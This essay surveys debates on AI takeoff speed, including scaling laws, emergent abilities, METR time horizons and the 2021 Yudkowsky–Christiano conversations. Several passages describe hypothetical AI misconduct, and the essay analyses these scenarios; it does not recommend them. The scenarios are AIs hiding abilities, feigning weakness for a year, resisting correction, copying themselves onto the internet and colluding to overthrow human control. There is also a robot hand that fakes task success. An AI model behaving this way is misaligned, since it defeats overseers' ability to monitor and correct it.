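| Share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself | Lead in calendar time | Lead in years of progress at the starting pace |
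|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 10 |
| 30% | 2.4 months | 2 |
| 10% | 1.5 months | 1.3 |

A lead of a given number of months becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, but a project that depends on public research will struggle to keep its lead from shrinking. Kokotajlo concluded that this difficulty makes dominance by one project unlikely if many projects contribute to takeoff. He still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead to dominate. His model doesn't support this unless a lead much smaller than 30 years' worth of progress is decisive.

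### Leaks, trade and rivals who join forces

A secretive project also has to prevent leaks. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could do better, because it has fewer secrets than an economy and would need to guard them for only a few years. He expected spying to speed up much less than research, since it still depends on people working their way into organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

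Stolen work also takes time to use. One commenter doubted that a slower team could learn to use the leader's code well in a few months, and another expected such learning to speed up along with everything else. A third said that in the age of battleships, a new design gave little lasting advantage, because every country with the necessary shipyards could switch to it. On that view, a lead in computing centres and chip factories would last longer than a lead in algorithms.

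Christiano objected that companies sell technology to pay for more research, so a project that refused to sell could buy less computing power and would fall behind. If its technology was so much better that this didn't matter, he argued, it could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies can support a project for years, as Google's parent company did with DeepMind. But another commenter expected AI research to absorb at least a tenth of such a fast-growing economy, more than even Google could fund without short-term profits. The commenter then offered Kokotajlo a better argument, that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. Companies now sell access to many leading AI models this way.

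Kokotajlo accepted much of this and suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the booming economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano had already agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. They still disagreed about companies. A commenter pointed out that the 30-year figure was based on great powers, while an AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had started about as small. He imagined a company, perhaps already under the control of its own AIs, gaining influence over a government by lobbying rather than fighting it.

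Rivals could also pool their research. Christiano expected such a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which firms trade with one another. Kokotajlo thought the leader could then buy or steal the coalition's discoveries, so the coalition would have to concentrate power in a few hands to keep its secrets. He also noted that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could defeat the strongest but seldom unite to do so. He thought two or three coalitions of similar strength were more likely than a single broad alliance. Two evenly matched coalitions would also prevent one project from dominating.

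Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to a decisive lead. In a later podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez, the guests argued that AI might make a disarming first strike more effective, but that nobody can test such a strike against the real target. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of an enemy's 1,000 warheads would still leave 50, so a large technological lead might be too risky to use.

### Warning and correction

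Barnett thought continuity mattered for safety because an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to resist correction. If each system is only slightly better than the last, people can use earlier systems to monitor new ones and shut down any that misbehave. He expected failures in that case to look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's, than a takeover.

Garfinkel likewise expected to see small deceptions before large ones. In one experiment he recalled, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to touch the object. But such warnings help only if people have time to learn from them.

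According to *takes on takeoff*, a jump creates a different problem. Safety methods that worked before it may stop working afterward, so their earlier success can give developers false confidence.

Combining the distinctions gives the following outcomes, with speed measured in calendar time.

| Progress | Warning and time to correct mistakes | If one project leads | If many projects keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
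| Smooth, over many years | Small failures come first, with time to fix them | Governments can see who leads, and the leader can afford to slow down | There is time to agree on rules, but competition discourages caution |
| Smooth, over months | People who track the trend see it coming, but have little time to act | A small lead may become decisive | Everyone has to solve the same problems at once, perhaps with help from slightly weaker AIs |
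| A jump, then slow growth | Little warning before the jump, but time to respond afterwards | Rivals and governments may catch up | The method has spread, so the response has to cover many projects |
| A jump, then fast growth | Almost none | The outcome depends on one project's preparations | Several projects would have to make the leap almost together |

Even if AI progress is smooth and slow, people may not respond to it. The writer who separated the three meanings of "discontinuity" warned that people might get used to each change and not notice how far AI had come. A sudden jump could at least alert them, if it left any time to act.

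Having many powerful systems may also make safety harder. A commenter on Barnett's list of takeoff definitions considered competition among AIs the most worrying case, because it would reward rapid improvement. If one system won, it would have been selected for winning, not for serving people. If none won, the AIs might respect property and the law but spend nearly all available resources on competing, leaving little for humans. This argument assumes that people can't limit the competition. A slow takeoff would give them more time to try, but they would have to restrain every serious competitor instead of a single leader.

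Rival AIs also might not keep one another in check. Kokotajlo could imagine powerful systems run by different groups deciding it was time to join forces and overthrow human control.

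## What did GPT-3 and scaling laws show about takeoff?

Before 2020, people arguing about whether AI progress would be smooth had few performance curves for general systems to draw on. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published some for language models, and in May they announced GPT-3, which was far larger than its predecessors. Both sides of the takeoff dispute could find support in the results.

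### How error falls with scale

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers measure its error by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They found that loss fell along a smooth power law as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the computing power, provided the other two were not holding it back. For computing power spent as efficiently as possible, the law is

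L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, and C₀ is about 310 million. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of only 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.76, compared with 1.98 for a tenth as much. That tenfold increase raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the right token from 14 percent to 17 percent.

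Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. They expected the loss curve to flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating such a scaling law as universal, because its slope can differ between experiments.

DeepMind corrected part of the result in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. For a tenfold increase, they recommended making the model 5.4 times as large but training it on only 1.9 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that their law was also a power law, with different coefficients. To test their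 conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text.

By Hoffmann's formula, the change lowers the loss from about 1.99 to 1.94, or less than 3 percent. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60 percent. So a small drop in loss can accompany a noticeable gain in ability. The correction also shows that developers following a smooth curve had missed, for two years, an improvement that required no extra training compute, though it was too small to put one project far ahead of the others.

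### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2 had in 2019. OpenAI used nearly the same design and trained it the same way, to predict the next token of text from the internet and books. Developers usually adapted such models to each new task by training them further on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead left the parameters unchanged and put an instruction, sometimes with worked examples, in the text the model read. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of the questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one, and 71.2 percent with several dozen. The last score matched or beat those of systems that were trained specifically for the test and, like GPT-3, had to answer from memory. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests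 of reading comprehension and logical inference.

The team trained eight models of different sizes and found that performance rose fairly smoothly with size on most tasks, and that larger models gained more from the examples. Arithmetic improved less smoothly. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right only about half the time and almost always failed at three-digit ones. The full model, 13 times as large, got nearly all the two-digit sums right and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones.

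GPT-3 was not much of a jump in size by the method AI Impacts used for past technologies. Brown and colleagues list earlier models that grew from 100 million parameters to 17 billion between June 2018 and February 2020, or roughly tenfold every nine months. GPT-3 was ten times as large as the last of them and came out three and a half months later, which puts it about half a year ahead of the trend. The trend covers only about 20 months, but half a year is far less than the ten years AI Impacts required.

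### Why both sides claimed the result

To gradualists, the scaling laws looked like the kind of progress Christiano had described. Developers could reduce error a little by using a little more computing power, and each model was a somewhat better version of the last. Getting from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had required no hidden insight, so the idea of a "secret sauce" looked less plausible.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern took GPT-3 as evidence that simple learning methods become generally intelligent when developers apply them to enough varied data with enough computing power. Gwern had suspected that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify, but GPT-3 passed that size with no sign of bending. If the hypothesis is right, AGI requires no new insight, which removes one reason to expect a sudden jump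 and one reason to expect a long wait.

Gwern stressed that nobody had predicted what the extra scale would bring. GPT-2 could summarise text, but GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, which OpenAI had not designed it to do. People soon got it to write jokes, poems and mostly working computer code, which would have been hard to predict from its scores on standard tests. Gwern asked how anyone could predict "what emerges when", which the loss curve did not show.

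Spending could also have leapt suddenly. GPT-3 had used only about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, and Gwern estimated that it cost millions of dollars, far less than the Manhattan Project. A rich company or government could therefore have tried a model hundreds of times as large. Christiano's argument depends on people having already invested in the steps before such a leap, but in 2020 they had not. Gwern wrongly doubted that GPT-3 would change many organisations' research or set off an arms race. The competition that followed brought AI much closer to the heavy investment Christiano had expected.

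Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 was straightforwardly on the path to AGI. In a 2021 exchange quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he said that it and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many video games, had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought such systems lacked something deeper, so he could infer little from their smooth progress about what would happen when someone found it. His side could also use GPT-3 as an example of one simple method producing ability in many fields at once.

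Alexander explained the worry about thresholds by comparing brains. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees without any dramatic result, then roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, who developed science and nuclear weapons. OpenAI increased its model's parameters about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If developers keep making such increases every few years, most may bring ordinary improvements, but one may let an AI take over the world.

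Alexander also compared the timescales of evolution and AI research. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to AI research since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. He called the comparison forced, and it is, because parameters are not neurons and companies can train models at every size between two well-known ones. Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument applies here too.

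### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability arrives abruptly. Gwern suggested how this might happen with addition. A network can easily reduce its error by memorising a few sums. But the network can't memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough training a general method of adding becomes the simpler solution. The network may then switch to it quickly. Addition accounts for a tiny part of all text, so the switch barely affects the overall loss, which averages over a vast number of such changes.

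Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases of this kind. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. This difference suggests that the size at which an ability appears also depends on data and training.

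In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, its chance of getting credit is p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
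| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's score with partial credit can rise steadily while its score for fully correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared. They also found that over 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, occurred under just two scoring methods, one that required the exact answer and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

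This is a good answer to the claim that something mysterious happens inside the model at a certain size. It helps less with the question of takeoff, because many real tasks also have no partial credit. A program with one serious bug may not run, and an attacker who gets nine of ten steps right may still fail to break into a computer. A model's usefulness can therefore jump even when its underlying skill improves smoothly. People can still use partial credit to anticipate the jump if they know which skill to measure.

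Later work found that the way tests are scored explains some jumps in ability but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even under smoother scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving small models extra training on a task made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They used this to predict the scale at which the ability would appear without the extra training. In the best cases, they could predict this using models trained with as little as a quarter of the computing power needed. The computing power used in training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, and at that pace the method would give up to about a year's warning.

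Developers can predict a model's loss well before they train it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast GPT-4's success on some of the problems in a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of that power. But the company said some abilities remained hard to predict.

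The implications for takeoff depend on how many such thresholds there are and how much each one matters. If thousands of abilities appear suddenly but at different times, their combined effect on the economy may still be gradual. One threshold could matter far more than the rest if it let AIs take over AI research. Neither the loss curves nor the studies of emergence show whether such a threshold exists.

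### The forecasts for the MATH benchmark

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model they tested got 6.9 percent right, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Hendrycks's team calculated that on this trend a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent, far more than anyone could build.

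That August, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores over the next four years. Their median forecasts were 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress they expected. But at the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent, almost the score forecast for 2025. The forecasters had also expected 57 percent on MMLU by June 2022, and Chinchilla had scored 67.5 percent.

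Minerva had 540 billion parameters, far fewer than 10^35. Google took an existing language model, trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and had it write out its reasoning step by step. Having the model try each problem many times and choosing the most common answer raised the score from about 34 percent to 50 percent. Each technique was already known or slightly extended a known one. The extrapolation from model size failed because it held everything else fixed.

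Gradualists often rely on trends in test scores, and the missed forecast weakens the case for doing so. But the score jumped ahead by about three years, less than a large discontinuity, and nobody gained a decisive lead from it. Combining several familiar improvements was also enough to produce a rapid rise, without a new kind of AI. Yudkowsky and Christiano later bet on an olympiad to test their own expectations about mathematics.

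### How smooth has progress looked since?

A test such as MATH becomes useless for tracking progress once models solve nearly all of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no upper limit. It estimates how long each task in a large set takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do the tasks. It then fits a curve showing how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 percent.

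METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do any two-hour job. Most of the test tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have answers that a computer can check. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

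When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, exponential growth fitted the data since 2019 much better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth has since sped up. The first three doubling times below come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The last comes from METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

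| Period | Time horizon doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

Greenblatt noted that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps, which fits a continuous takeoff. The shortening doubling times also fit the gradualist expectation that progress would accelerate before AIs did all the research, though they don't show what is causing the acceleration.

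Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By November, according to Faisal, the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week.

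These long horizons are uncertain. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since added longer tasks, but it mostly had to estimate how long they would take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times could still make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

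A straight line on METR's chart also doesn't mean that tasks become harder at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So part of the earlier trend made progress look faster than it was, and the same doubling time at longer horizons represents more improvement.

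Models look less capable on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on internal tasks to estimate horizons at 80 percent reliability of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's newest tests point to the same weakness. It asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and none of the results was good enough. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

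This unevenness is consistent with both sides' expectations. AIs may gradually get better at work that needs judgement, as they did at programming. Or weak judgement may be the main limit on AIs that are already very strong at checkable work, in which case fixing it could have a sudden effect.

The speedup in AI research has already begun. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Christiano described a similar stage in 2021, in which AI doubles the field's pace before AI can improve itself without people. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,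 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check how much of the speedup AI caused.

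## What did Yudkowsky and his critics argue about takeoff in the 2021 conversations?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and several people who disagreed with him began a series of text chats on Discord. He talked mostly with Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. Ajeya Cotra, Nate Soares, Rob Bensinger and Rohin Shah joined some of the chats, as did Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety research. MIRI published the logs that winter almost unedited, including the misunderstandings.

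Much of the series is about how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe. Takeoff came up because Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's 2018 essay. On 14 September Yudkowsky typed out his objections as he read it, and Christiano joined him online that evening. They continued a week later, and Cotra often worked out what they disagreed about.

According to MIRI, Christiano thought developers already had essentially the technology for AGI, in systems like GPT-3, and needed to scale it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to build AGI, and that whoever figured it out might soon have a system able to save or destroy the world.

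### Does most of the technology bring most of the effect?

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the claim that a slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much. He argued that an AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's intelligence, and might not have even 10 percent of its effect. Technology has to produce ability, which then has to produce results in the world, and he pointed out that either step can have a threshold. AlphaGo consisted almost entirely of familiar parts, yet it broke the trend in Go. The first critical nuclear pile came only about an hour after a nearly critical one.

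The objection shows that a similar predecessor doesn't guarantee a similar effect. But Christiano claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the world-ending system. He had not meant to count insights, and he told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view about how much of the technology an earlier system would contain.

Yudkowsky suggested that an ability could arrive all at once if an AI didn't work at all until its developers learned about a technique such as batch normalisation, which makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it to happen to the best systems in a busy field, because their developers have already found the easy fixes. More generally, he would be surprised if a research programme produced something worth far more than the programme had cost.

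AlphaGo was hard to reconcile with Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. He first estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about six years ahead of the earlier trend, then raised this to about ten after rechecking DeepMind's ratings. Ten years was the size of jump AI Impacts had looked for in past technologies. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory taking on work previously done by individual programmers, and expected no such gap once an industry had put trillions of dollars into AI research. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

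### Thresholds in the outside world

Because of an AI's surroundings, a small gain in its ability can also cause a large jump in its effect. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean. It does nothing because it would get caught. A slightly better AI, able to hide everything, acts against them.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, so its best plan is to spend a year pretending to be less intelligent than it is. People would see disappointing progress, followed by a catastrophe.

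Yudkowsky also argued that events can be abrupt even when the physics behind them is smooth. For example, the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not follow a news story a tenth as big the year before. A truck bomb had killed six people at the World Trade Center in 1993, but this fits his argument, because he had allowed for smaller precursors and said that the world's response to them could still be disproportionately small compared with its response in 2001.

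The concealment argument explains why an AI's visible effects might jump, but it doesn't show that its abilities would. It also requires that no earlier, clumsier AI reveals its plans. Tallinn asked about this stage, and Yudkowsky gave better than even odds that an AI would plot openly before it realised that it should hide its plans. But he expected developers to explain the plotting away, or to train the AI until the plotting disappeared and then congratulate themselves. His forecast of a sudden catastrophe therefore depends partly on a low opinion of how developers would behave.

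Tallinn had suggested that an AI might take its time, since AlphaGo played for the surest win rather than the quickest. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would prefer a sure win to a quick one, but argued that if it waited in secret until it was almost certain to succeed, its attack would still seem sudden to its victims.

Christiano thought that if a system could end the world without warning, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear without warning. By the end of the first evening, he had concluded that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to prevent such products. That removed the most obvious way to test their disagreement in advance.

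### How long would a foom take?

Yudkowsky's third objection was that human history contains nothing like an AI improving itself. People can't read their own source code, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies. He described a hypothetical company that uses an AI on a dozen internal projects and then sets the next version to work on improving itself. The results are exciting, so the company gives it ten times as much computing power. The AI becomes more general, realises that it should hide its abilities, and builds a better version of itself elsewhere on the internet. He insisted that this was only one possibility, and that finding a flaw in it would not refute his argument.

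Christiano compared AI overtaking human researchers to human culture overtaking biological evolution. He argued that culture overtook evolution when it became as fast as evolution, not when it became infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly hominid intelligence had been just as fast as natural selection. The question was reasonable because nobody has a common unit for measuring the two.

Cotra made the disagreement more precise by asking whether AI would go from subhuman to superhuman in something like two hours or two years. Christiano ruled out two hours because he expected an AI that could foom in two years to come first, years before one that could do it in two hours. He guessed that the time a foom takes would halve about once a year. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower foom would be possible first, but not that years would separate the two.

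A short calculation shows how much depends on the curve being smooth. AIs that start later need less time to foom. If the time needed keeps halving at a steady rate, the first AI to finish will take about 1.44 times the halving period (the period divided by ln 2). With Christiano's yearly halving, its foom would take 17 months. With monthly halving, it would take about six weeks. For the first foom to finish to take only two hours, the time needed would have to halve every 83 minutes.

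If the time an AI needs to foom falls along any plausible smooth curve, Christiano is right that the two-hour foom never happens. Yudkowsky had to deny that the curve is smooth, and he did. He didn't think GPT-3 would foom even with a billion times as long to think. As Cotra put it, the time needed must drop at some point from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expected the first finite time to be short, and Christiano expected it to be long.

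Yudkowsky compared the drop to a nuclear pile going critical. Alexander found this confusing, because a pile loses neutrons but an AI keeps its improvements, so any AI that can keep improving itself is critical in some sense. He imagined Elon Musk with an immortal, editable computer for a brain, who needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The next change may take longer, because he has used up the easiest one, or less time, because he is cleverer. Either way, nothing happens suddenly. The pile comparison works only if an AI can run out of improvements it is clever enough to find, as in Yudkowsky's intelligence fizzle.

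Alexander also doubted that there would be a long gap between AIs that help a little with research and AIs that do all of it. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems. AI could likewise do most of the work before it can do the rest.

Yudkowsky was more definite about where runaway self-improvement begins. He told Tallinn that an AI well above John von Neumann's level would clearly be able to improve itself to superintelligence. He thought von Neumann himself could very likely do it if he could think some thoughts at high speed, read his own source code and test altered copies of himself. Noticeably less able people might manage it too, and an AI made of parts that are easy to test separately might start from below the human level. In 2013 he had similarly guessed that the starting point was somewhere below a von Neumann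 with a computer's advantages.

Tallinn pictured the runaway point as the edge of a pit. He thought the human genome had ended up right at the edge, and that this limits how sharp the edge can be. Yudkowsky added that an AI project might go down a slide before reaching the edge, where more computing power keeps bringing large gains. He said his model did not strongly constrain how fast the slide would be.

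### Does self-improvement get messier in practice?

Ngo thought that Yudkowsky's early writing relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, an optimiser repeatedly applied to itself. He thought that even good abstractions get messier in the real world, and he found Christiano's arguments for substantial progress before any such takeoff pretty strong.

Yudkowsky replied that you can't predict anything from messiness unless you can say which way it changes the outcome. Ngo thought he could, because it makes the abstraction less applicable. Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something important, but said he had learned this from AlphaZero and deep learning, not from Christiano. Developers had obtained powerful systems by running fairly simple methods on thousands of chips, before any AI improved itself. He compared his mistake to theorizing, perhaps correctly, about how an app will cope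 with a million users when the company is about to fail because it can't hire enough programmers.

Yudkowsky also said he had never claimed that AI would reach human-level generality through self-improvement, only that self-improvement would take it much further once it was capable enough. His 2013 paper is consistent with this, since it left open whether human researchers would have to bring AI most of the way.

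Ngo then argued that you can predict what will happen from a correct argument about self-improvement only if you also assume that nothing else will make it much less relevant. If people in 2008 had learned that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, he said, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AGI, even without knowing what the revolution was. Yudkowsky agreed that forecasters should state this extra assumption explicitly, but he saw no reason to expect the next surprise to be exactly the kind that would make AI safer.

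Forethought's later paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines two obstacles that might be part of the mess. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments AIs can run in parallel, and training each new generation could take months. At three months per run, training eight generations would take two years, however quickly the AIs think between runs. Forethought concludes that these obstacles would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient. This supports Ngo's view of how fast self-improvement would be more than his view of whether it matters.

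### Aeroplanes, bombs and start-ups

Christiano complained that his own comparisons covered almost every technology, including computers, cars, rockets and solar panels, while Yudkowsky compared AI to nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as well use the Wright brothers' Flyer, since the brothers had built prototypes but none that flew 80 percent slower.

Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important. Aviation became an industry as the machine improved, and he thought so few people had worked on flight before then because the first machines were worth so little. The history supports him, since the Flyer's first flight, in 1903, covered only 120 feet, and nobody flew non-stop across the Atlantic until 1919. Flight had a sharp threshold in ability, but its effects took many years to appear. An AI might be different because it could improve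 itself, but that argument depends on self-improvement and gets no support from the aeroplane example.

The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano, who called it the outer limit of what seemed plausible. He thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country responsible for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. But he also noted that the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. This second figure supports Yudkowsky's side, because a small part of a huge military effort produced the decisive weapon.

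Bensinger thought that such comparisons were mostly irrelevant, because the effect of a first aeroplane, bomb or AGI depends on how it works, not on what people consider impressive. In his view, estimating the power of the first nuclear bomb meant studying chain reactions rather than the steam engine. Shah answered that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump even before anyone could do the calculation. He saw nothing comparable in AI. Ngo thought people could still learn from history how effort turns into insight, and in which direction their forecasts tend to be wrong.

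Bensinger's advice is good for anyone who can do the calculation, but nobody could do it for intelligence, so the participants kept returning to history.

Yudkowsky's questions about the predecessors of Amazon and Bitcoin were part of a wider argument about secrets. The investor Peter Thiel holds that a good start-up depends on a truth that hardly anyone else knows. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's essay assumed that there would be no such secret on the path to AGI, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial method before someone else had spent $100 million. He wrote that such an efficient world would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19. In the real world, about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo while companies were spending billions on other kinds of software.

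Christiano's position was less extreme. He thought most things take a lot of work, and that larger rewards usually attract more people to do it. On this view, secrets can exist but should be rarer where more money is at stake.

Bitcoin shows that a predecessor can contain much of an invention but have almost none of its effect. Its founding paper cites Hashcash and b-money, two proposals from the 1990s that supplied important parts of the design but never became widely used currencies. But Christiano thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021, so it is weak evidence about technologies that attract heavy investment from the start.

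A LessWrong reader found a weakness in Christiano's rule that crowded fields progress smoothly, which is that whether a field is crowded depends on where you draw its boundary. When Amazon opened in 1995, many companies sold books but few sold them online. Similarly, the method that leads to AGI could come from a little-explored part of an enormous industry. Yudkowsky expected something like this, though he could imagine AGI coming from the most crowded part. The best general systems of 2026 do come from there. It is still an open question whether the last step to AGI will too, and Byrnes and Greenblatt later argued about it.

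### Differences between brains

According to MIRI, Yudkowsky also argued that gradualism predicts too little variation between individual humans. If small differences in design had only small effects, a few people should not accomplish so much more than everyone else. This argument resembles the objection about von Neumann that had troubled Christiano in 2018.

Part of the variation comes from how society rewards achievement, since the first person to prove a theorem gets nearly all the credit. A small advantage could bring an AI outsized rewards for the same reason. But if human ability varies widely, a steadily improving AI needs longer to get from ordinary to outstanding. Christiano expected AIs to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. Chess and Go programs had taken decades to get from strong amateur to world champion, though he expected progress on later tasks to take years.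 Yudkowsky predicted that the time AIs took to cross the human range would keep shrinking, as he thought it had between chess and Go.

Cotra asked what would change if humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. Yudkowsky said that would be a very different world, where intelligence would be less dangerous by default because more of the same material would predictably bring more of the same results. Christiano thought we probably live in that world. He extrapolated from the relationship between brain size and intelligence among people, and placed a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, at an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky questioned the comparison because many people with IQs that low have damaged brains rather than small ones.

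He also asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, had not become generally intelligent, and why large dinosaurs had not done so long before. Christiano and Cotra suggested that elephants have fewer synapses. A 2014 count by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues partly supports them. The count found about 5.6 billion neurons in an African elephant's cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. But this doesn't explain why elephants never evolved more.

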